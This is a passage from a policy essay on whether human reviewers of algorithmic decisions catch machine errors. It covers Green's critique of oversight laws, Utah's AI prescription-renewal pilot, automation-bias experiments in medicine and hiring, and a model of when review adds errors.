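Defenders can reply that some safeguards, such as a train's emergency brake, are valuable even though people seldom use them. A low override rate may also mean that the software is usually right. The World Economic Forum cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool on about 2% of them. The radiologists were right nearly nine times out of ten, and found hundreds of blood clots that the tool alone would have missed.

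The study supports the view that the power to override is valuable, but only for people who are well placed to use it. Radiologists are trained to read scans without software and could see the evidence for themselves, whereas the warehouse manager sees only a score. The figures also don't show how many of the tool's mistakes the radiologists accepted, which matters just as much to the patients.

Article 26 of the Act also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. Suppose the manager rejects ten of the forty names because a faulty scanner has undercounted those workers' work. Her employer then has a reason to suspend the software. If she approves all forty, the company may never learn that the scanner is broken.

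## The case against relying on individual reviewers

Even if the law ensures that the warehouse manager has training, authority, the rota and a working "reject" button, she may still approve all forty names. Critics who conclude that a required human decision may protect nobody disagree about the remedy. Some want stronger institutions to test a system and its reviewers before anyone relies on them, while others want fewer human decisions wherever software does better without a person.

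### Green's case against human oversight policies

The best-known argument for stronger institutions comes from Ben Green of the University of Michigan. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

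Green argues first that people can't do what these policies ask of them. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions changes little where a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision, as in many of the cases that cause public outcry. Discretion helps only if officials override the right outputs, and the experiments Green cites suggest that they often override the wrong ones. For a review to be "meaningful", the reviewer is supposed to be able to overrule the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the software, that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Staff are also poorly matched to the task, because the agency asks them to find mistakes in software it bought because the software predicts better than they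 do.

Green also argues that requiring a human to decide makes people too comfortable with bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of a man named Loomis because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't make it any more accurate.

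This step assumes that officials would have rejected or repaired the system if nobody had promised them a human reviewer. Sometimes they would have used it without one. Michigan ran MIDAS that way, and the fraud accusations it made without review were wrong far more often than those a person had reviewed. A poor reviewer may therefore be better than none, and Green does not want agencies to let algorithms run alone. He objects to legislators treating the reviewer as a reason to accept a system they would otherwise refuse.

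Part of his argument holds no matter how good the reviewers are. A reviewer who catches every false match by a police face recognition system also makes mass surveillance work better, which doesn't address the concerns of people who object to the surveillance itself.

### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human to decide also affects who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match. As Green recounts, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

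The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of those officers a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure she could hardly control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators assumed it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. They received much of the blame, although the plant's designers had given them a misleading panel.

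Crootof and colleagues' "liability sponge" is similar to a moral crumple zone, but they suspect some designers of creating it deliberately. A moral crumple zone can also form by accident. If the picker in the heavy-goods aisle wins her case, the company may discipline the manager who clicked "approve" and leave the approval screen unchanged.

A rule that specifies who must decide therefore also identifies who is likely to be blamed, and it may even reward companies for having someone to blame. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague references to a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They point out that an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human played a role in theirs.

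Green would judge reviewers by whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch the error, and would hold agency leaders responsible for adopting the system. A drafter could write this as a rule that an employer may not use a reviewer's approval as a defence, or punish her for giving it, unless the employer can show that she had the time and information to decide differently. Complete immunity for reviewers would go too far, because it would also protect a manager who had the rota in front of her and didn't look at it.

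### Testing the reviewers before deployment

Green's remedy starts by requiring agencies to justify in writing that an algorithm is appropriate for a high-stakes decision before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police face recognition. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

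| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

Robodebt's income averaging would have belonged in the top left corner of the grid, because the calculation needed little discretion but the method was unreliable. The grid is weaker on the right-hand side, where decisions need more discretion, because Green's view that algorithms can't exercise discretion predates current language models.

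If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also provide evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will do the job. The agency should adopt the system only if decisions improve and people can perform the oversight expected of them. It should then keep monitoring the system, because the way staff use it changes.

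Such a trial has to count the mistakes the reviewer makes as well as those she corrects. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 but also overturns 30 of the 950 correct ones. There are now 60 errors instead of 50, but an agency that counted only her corrections would report a success. The two kinds of error may not matter equally. If her 30 mistakes let slow workers keep their jobs and her 20 corrections save good workers from dismissal, a legislator might still prefer to have the reviewer. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the trial begins, what counts as an improvement.

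This is a more demanding test than anything in SB 947 or the AI Act, because the agency can be refused permission to rely on its reviewers. But if the test files omit the same facts as the software, such as the move to the heavy-goods aisle, the reviewers can pass the trial and still miss the picker's case.

### Approval by elected bodies

The last stage of Green's remedy is democratic approval. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its plan and must respond to public comments.

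A 2026 proposal goes further and would have Congress approve government uses of AI in designated domains. The required human decision would then be about the deployment rather than each case. Legislators are well placed to catch a flaw that affects everyone. A committee that had read a description of Robodebt could have asked why the software averaged people's income, a question no caseworker with a single file had the power to settle. But legislators voting on a deployment won't learn of one worker's change of aisle, so somebody still has to hear individual complaints.

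Choosing the domains would also raise the same difficulties as drafting a list, and an approval can go out of date with the next version of the software. A parliament may also grant approval without examining a particular system, as Bavaria's did when it approved fully automated decisions for the state's authorities in general. Approval gives more protection if it covers one described use, rests on published test results and expires after a fixed period or a substantial change.

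### Review that lapses: prescription renewals in Utah

People who want fewer human decision points can cite the same doubts about reviewers. If a doctor approves nearly everything the software proposes, she may do more good with other work. A regulator can therefore require human review at first and let the requirement lapse once the software has proved reliable.

Utah is trying this with repeat prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.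 Doctronic's software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The original list covers 192 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances. The software checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors must review | When |
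|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the doctor starts as a gate and becomes an auditor whose findings mostly help later patients. The signed agreement requires review for 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead repeats a report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

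A doctor was still authorising every renewal when Fortune (2026) announced the pilot as AI prescribing with "no doctor required". This was still the case seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's first term ended on 24 October 2026 and could be extended once by up to a year. By then Utah had also launched pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Legion's software renews some psychiatric drugs, and doctors must review its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

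The pilot has a stronger case than its critics sometimes admit. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and running out of medicine also harms patients. Doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the software may be replacing a quick signature rather than a careful examination. The Utah Medical Board (2026) argues, however, that each renewal calls for a clinical decision about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for years. In April 2026 the board demanded that the pilot be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied, accurately, that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, but it did not defend the later phases.

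The board also wanted medical professionals to review such proposals before launch, which is close to Green's remedy. It had learned of this one only after it launched. Utah has since formed a joint working group with the board and used a presentation to its members, *Healthcare AI*, to ask for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

### What counts as proven performance

Fierce Healthcare reports that, in early results covering five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, doctors therefore initially questioned about six renewals and considered about nine referrals overly cautious. When a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, the approval rate rose to 97%. A renewal counted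 as appropriate if either doctor approved it, so a second opinion could only raise the rate.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its own update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

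Agreement between doctors and software can be a misleading measure of performance if the doctors see the software's recommendation first, because automation bias may lead them to agree with it. The state told the board that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but if the agreement results from automation bias, the evidence for dropping the doctors' review comes from the same bias that made it useless. Doctors who decided before seeing the recommendation would provide a much better comparison.

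The doctors also review too few renewals to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, each patient has one renewal, and the doctors recognise every such mistake. The chance of finding none is about 78% (0.999²⁵⁰) in the first 250 patients and 29% in the first 1,250. If the software later handles 10,000 renewals a month, it will make about ten dangerous mistakes a month, and a 5% sample of that month's renewals has about a 40% chance of including any of them.

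The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't set the level of agreement that would end the first phase. The state can stop the pilot at any time, so officials can insist on good results, but neither Doctronic nor a patient can tell in advance what results are good enough. A stricter rule would set a maximum rate of serious errors, require enough cases to detect that rate for each group of drugs, and restart the count when the software changes. The last condition matters because Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and the doctors would not have checked the tuned version.

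In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns of scope creep. She says that once people accept one use of AI in health care, they soon allow far more of it than they first imagined.

Utah's licensing division promises not to act against providers merely for being the named prescribers of renewals that the software authorised. Patients can still sue the company. This keeps providers out of the moral crumple zone, where they would take the blame for the software's errors, but their names remain on decisions they may never have seen.

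### Leaving compliance work to software

Human review is only part of the cost of regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to take over much of the other compliance work, such as following changes in the law, monitoring for incidents, training staff and filing reports. They propose "automatability triggers", which would bring a law into force only when software can do the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting AI models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the government found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%.

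Under O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal, a duty begins once good software makes it affordable, whereas in Utah good software ends a duty to involve a human. They acknowledge the obvious danger that the risk arises before the software is available.

They would also let companies cite their use of an approved tool as evidence that they had complied. A company that used the tool properly might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume that it had obeyed the law unless someone proved otherwise. Companies that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose that protection.

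O'Keefe and Frazier think many tasks of government should remain exclusively human, and they expect work that by its nature needs human input to stay expensive. Their idea could make a demanding review more practical. Suppose the warehouse manager needs 40 minutes to collect the scan logs, the rota and a worker's statement, and 15 minutes to judge the case. Forty files take her almost 37 hours. If software collects the material, they take her ten. That weakens the employers' complaint about California's proposed duty to investigate independently. But the manager would then depend on software to choose her evidence, so the rule would have to specify what every file must contain.

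### Whether people are owed a human decision

Green's trials and Utah's phases both evaluate human decisions by their results. The strongest reply to both is that a person may be owed a human decision whatever the results. More accurate verdicts wouldn't justify convicting someone at a trial she wasn't allowed to attend, and on this view accuracy can't justify letting a machine make decisions that determine a person's livelihood either.

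One reason is dignity. A statistical system assesses the picker using the outcomes of other workers with similar data. She can explain herself, and out of respect for her, someone who understands what it is to lose a job should listen and answer. The researcher Reuben Binns makes a related argument about individual justice, which requires treating each case on its own merits. Green cites him for the view that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context.

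Another reason is accountability. A manager can explain her reasons, face questions about them in court and lose her job if they were bad. None of this applies to a model, and the company behind it can always promise a better version.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that none of four grounds supports a general right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. Machines are sometimes more accurate. A procedure can let people submit evidence to a machine and receive reasons, while many officials decide without hearing anyone. Human officials also sort people into categories, often without admitting it. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision"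 that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose the software gives 100 pickers a 95% chance of being slow without a good excuse, and 95 of them are. The score is perfectly calibrated, but if all 100 are dismissed, five workers, including the one in the heavy-goods aisle, lose their jobs unfairly. Huq could fairly answer that human managers make such mistakes too. But someone who asked the five for their side could have told them apart from the rest, which better calibration alone would not do.

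That supports a right to be heard more than a right to a human decision, because a current language model could also interview the picker, perhaps more patiently than her manager would. But the model can't be held accountable for the dismissal afterwards. The argument from accountability is therefore harder for Huq to rebut, at least where an employer or a state does something serious to a person against her will. It is much weaker for a decision about a broadcasting fee.

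Taken seriously, the right would require more of the decider than most existing rules do. Forty half-hour meetings would take the warehouse manager 20 hours, and just clicking "approve" would respect neither dignity nor accountability. The right also differs from a safety check because its holder can waive it. Doctronic's patients consent to the program and can ask for a doctor at any point, which largely meets the argument from dignity but does little for safety. A worker who receives a dismissal letter knows she has something to contest, but a patient has no reason to call a doctor when the software renews a drug she asked for but should have stopped taking.

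## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Someone with a right to a human decision has it even if the human decides worse than the software. But most rules on human review are based on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving people a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject. Ideally, researchers also count how many of the correct ones people reject.

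### Recruiters, lenders and biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. They then showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

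About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they were using, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, and participants were equally likely to follow either system. Participants who decided without AI tended to favour women. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and its users discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

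Yet participants hardly deferred to the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. But the bias in the software's advice still shifted participants' choices. EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the results for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, though, and participants couldn't interview applicants.

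People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. The white and non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to set its racial bias. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no difference.

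The 90% figure probably overstates how often people would follow an AI against good evidence. When candidates are equally qualified, a recommendation works as a tie-breaker, and accepting it is not unreasonable in any single case. The bias shows only across many cases, so a reviewer who reads one file at a time will not see it.

### Doctors checking language models

Right and wrong answers are clearer in medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor addressed all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft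 patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Ninety per cent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. The experiment was small, but many clinics already give their doctors this task.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which AI errors misled doctors despite their training. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. So the doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most employers would give a reviewer. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse, because every participant had taken the course.

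Warnings about particular cases helped more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The traffic light also makes reviewers depend on more models, and it can't flag a mistake that all of them make.

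A regulator deciding whether to require a doctor needs to know whether a doctor using AI does better than the AI alone. Most trials are less encouraging about this than about whether AI improves doctors' work, which is what a hospital wants to know. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two later trials, one on managing patients' care and one on diagnosis, in which AI did help doctors, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

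Doctors have done much better at removing invented facts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six emergency doctors deleted the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. According to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

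### Knee scans, tissue samples and mammograms

Image-reading experiments can separate the errors that a machine causes from those that people would have made anyway. In a laboratory experiment in China, forty clinicians from twenty hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it.

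The forty clinicians made 290 mistakes when using AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it, so the researchers attributed them to automation bias. Of the twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards, none believed that the AI had misled them. The researchers had warned the clinicians beforehand not to rely on diagnoses that the screen marked as uncertain, but these were the diagnoses on which the AI most often misled them.

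The clinicians and the AI together did better than either did separately, so the 45.5% does not mean that human review failed. Of every 1,000 readings, the AI got about 91 wrong, and the clinicians reached the right answer in 61 of those. They got only about six wrong of the 909 that the AI got right. These are among the best results for human reviewers in these experiments, even though automation bias accounts for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

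Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did less well. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

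| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study did not use a real product, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong in 30% of cases. The figures are therefore better evidence of how strongly a trusted suggestion can influence radiologists than of how many cancers they miss.

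### Judges and child-welfare workers

Researchers found the same mixed results before language models came into use. In 2019 Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, ran experiments with Yiling Chen in which online participants used a risk score to predict how defendants would behave before trial. The score improved the participants' predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone, and the participants were poor at judging how accurate the score was.

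Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time a technical fault gave them some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

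Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. The successful judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking details. A rule that gives every judge the same power to override will therefore have very different effects depending on the judge.

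Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. The knee experiment is an exception, because the AI alone beat the average clinician but the combination still gained.

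### When review adds more errors than it removes

Whether a reviewer reduces the number of errors depends partly on how accurate the software is. Suppose she corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and overturns 4% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she corrects 30 errors but introduces 38.

Her 4% applies to a much larger number of cases than her 60% does, and the imbalance grows as the machine improves:

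| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Correct ones she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

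*e* > *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

The threshold for this reviewer is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or 6.25%. It is about 1% for the clinicians in the knee experiment, who caught 67% of the AI's errors and overturned 0.7% of its correct answers. They would still be useful with a much more accurate machine, mainly because they rarely overturned a correct answer.

The rates at which reviewers catch machine errors and overturn correct recommendations won't stay fixed when the software changes. A reviewer who seldom meets a mistake may stop looking for one, and the mistakes a better machine still makes may be harder to spot. She may also overturn fewer correct recommendations as her trust grows. An agency can't predict the combined effect, so it has to measure both rates again after a major update.

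The balance also shifts if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If all 1,000 recommendations are to dismiss a warehouse worker, and an unfair dismissal does twice as much harm as keeping a slow worker, the reviewer prevents 60 units of harm and causes 38, so her review is worth having. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an unfair dismissal has to do at least 6.6 times as much harm as keeping a slow worker for her review to be worth having.

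The same calculation applies to the software that renews prescriptions in Utah. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the doctor again stops 60% of the dangerous renewals and 4% of the safe ones. Her review then does more good than harm only if a dangerous renewal is more than about 67 times as bad as a needless delay. That may well be true for blood thinners but probably isn't for a skin cream, which is a reason to set the length of the review phase separately for each group of drugs.

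Regulators can also limit the errors a reviewer can introduce. Under the Medicare Advantage rules, a clinician must review refusals but not approvals, so the worst she can do is approve a treatment that the patient didn't need. Regulators can also require a second person to check the cases where the reviewer overturned the software's decision. The original example has 68 of these. If the second reviewer upholds all 30 good corrections and reverses half of the 38 bad ones, 39 errors remain, fewer than the software made alone. This requires 68 extra checks rather than another 1,000.

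### What successful reviewers had

Successful reviewers usually had information that did not come from the machine. The hotline staff had family records and the caller's account, and someone who corrects a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said. The people screening CVs had only the CVs. But independent evidence helps only people who can interpret it confidently. In the mammogram experiment, most readers without long experience followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the image.

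A machine's explanation of its output is a poor substitute for evidence the reviewer can check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it where checking the answer was easy compared with working it out from scratch. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A rule that gives the warehouse manager the software's reasons for a low score might therefore make her more likely to accept the score, whereas a copy of the rota would let her check it.

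Experts are better at catching an AI's errors, but they also benefit less from its help. In the knee experiment, the AI misled specialists 1.6 times each on average, and clinicians from outside the specialty 4.5 times each. But it also corrected 36 mistakes per non-specialist, compared with about four per specialist. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. An employer that wants more accurate staff will therefore give the tool to beginners, even though a regulator needs experts to catch its errors.

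The evidence on how time affects review is mixed. Under time pressure, the rate at which pathologists abandoned correct answers stayed at about 7%, but their errors seemed to get larger. People also don't always use the time they have. The clinicians in the knee experiment had no deadline, yet they cut their reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds a scan once they had AI. A minimum time per file makes careful review possible, but the reviewer still needs something to check.

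Feedback may be the condition employers neglect most. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they asked for guidance on when to override it. Clinicians who are sure the AI has never misled them have no reason to change how they use it. In medicine, a later operation or biopsy can settle the question, but an employer who rejects an applicant or dismisses a picker almost never finds out how that person would have done. This may be why experience of hiring did not protect the CV screeners. The closest substitute is to include cases with known answers and show reviewers how they did.

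Researchers have also tried having people decide before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate it, since the pathologists still abandoned 38 correct answers after committing to an estimate. But the estimates made it possible to count those cases.

A more drastic version is to withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. Using the two rounds of answers, the researchers in the knee experiment simulated hiding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans and letting clinicians decide those alone. The AI would have misled clinicians 42% less often and corrected them only 3% less often, though their total mistakes would have dropped by just 9%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied a similar method in which a second model chooses which predictions to hide,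 and concluded that it can improve the joint performance of people and AI. A regulator could use this method to have software enforce an otherwise vague duty to pay special attention to doubtful cases, provided that the software can identify them.

None of this helps if the reviewer doesn't want to find mistakes. Participants in the Commission's interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight* (2025) lists overseers' good intentions among the things organisations wrongly take for granted. Experimenters usually pay participants for accuracy, or at least don't penalise it, so their results may overstate how well reviewers perform when employers reward speed.

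### Losing the skill to review

These experiments mostly test people who learned their work without AI, and fewer reviewers will have done so in future. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers stay competent by practising work that the software now does. A lawyer who has spent two years checking AI-drafted contracts may no longer notice a strategic omission, because she has stopped drafting contracts herself. On this view, oversight weakens as the machine improves, even if the rule, the reviewer's post and her formal authority stay the same.

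The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. When experienced doctors there performed colonoscopies without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. These doctors still performed the procedure themselves, so they got more practice than people who only approve outputs.

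New staff are a harder problem because they may never acquire the skill. Even the inexperienced radiologists who rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion had trained on images without AI. If a profession hires people straight into reviewing, in twenty years it may have nobody with the experience that helps some of today's reviewers catch errors.

The Forum's article recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the system, just as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A rule could require each reviewer to decide, say, one file in twenty with the machine's output hidden. A manager with 40 files a week would decide two this way. If each took an extra half hour, the practice would add an hour to her week, and after a year the company would have about a hundred independent decisions to compare with the software's. This only works where people can still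 do the task unaided. Nobody can score a million card payments for fraud by hand, so for such systems a regulator should rely on testing the software and having someone monitor its results in bulk.

### Choosing the decider and the basis

The evidence favours giving the decision to someone who has information the machine lacks, such as the shift supervisor in the warehouse. Seniority and general training in AI matter less. A reviewer who checks a dismissal only against the software's own data, as SB 947 allows, is in much the same position as the people who screened CVs.

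The basis for a decision should also include the order in which reviewers receive the material. If a rule requires reviewers to write down their reasons before they see the software's recommendation, it should also require them to record why they change their minds. Writing reasons first takes longer than reading the recommendation first, so it suits dismissals better than parking fines. Drafters could reserve it for decisions that are both serious and hard to undo.

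A regulator could require employers to test their reviewers in a trial like the ones Green proposes, instead of requiring "competence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so results from radiology can't establish that a personnel manager will catch errors. Each employer or supplier would have to run its own test, with its own screens. Small firms that use the same software in the same way could share a test.

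Sometimes no available reviewer is both informed and impartial. The supervisor may know about the aisle but dislike the picker, while a manager at head office is impartial but knows nothing about either. The company could then have the supervisor supply the facts and the manager decide.

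## Whether a regulator can tell a decision from a signature

An inspector who visits the warehouse a year after the forty dismissals can't watch the manager decide. He has only the company's records, which contain forty approvals, each with a name and a time. He can use records like these to work out how long the manager spent on each case and how often she disagreed with the software.

### Seconds per case

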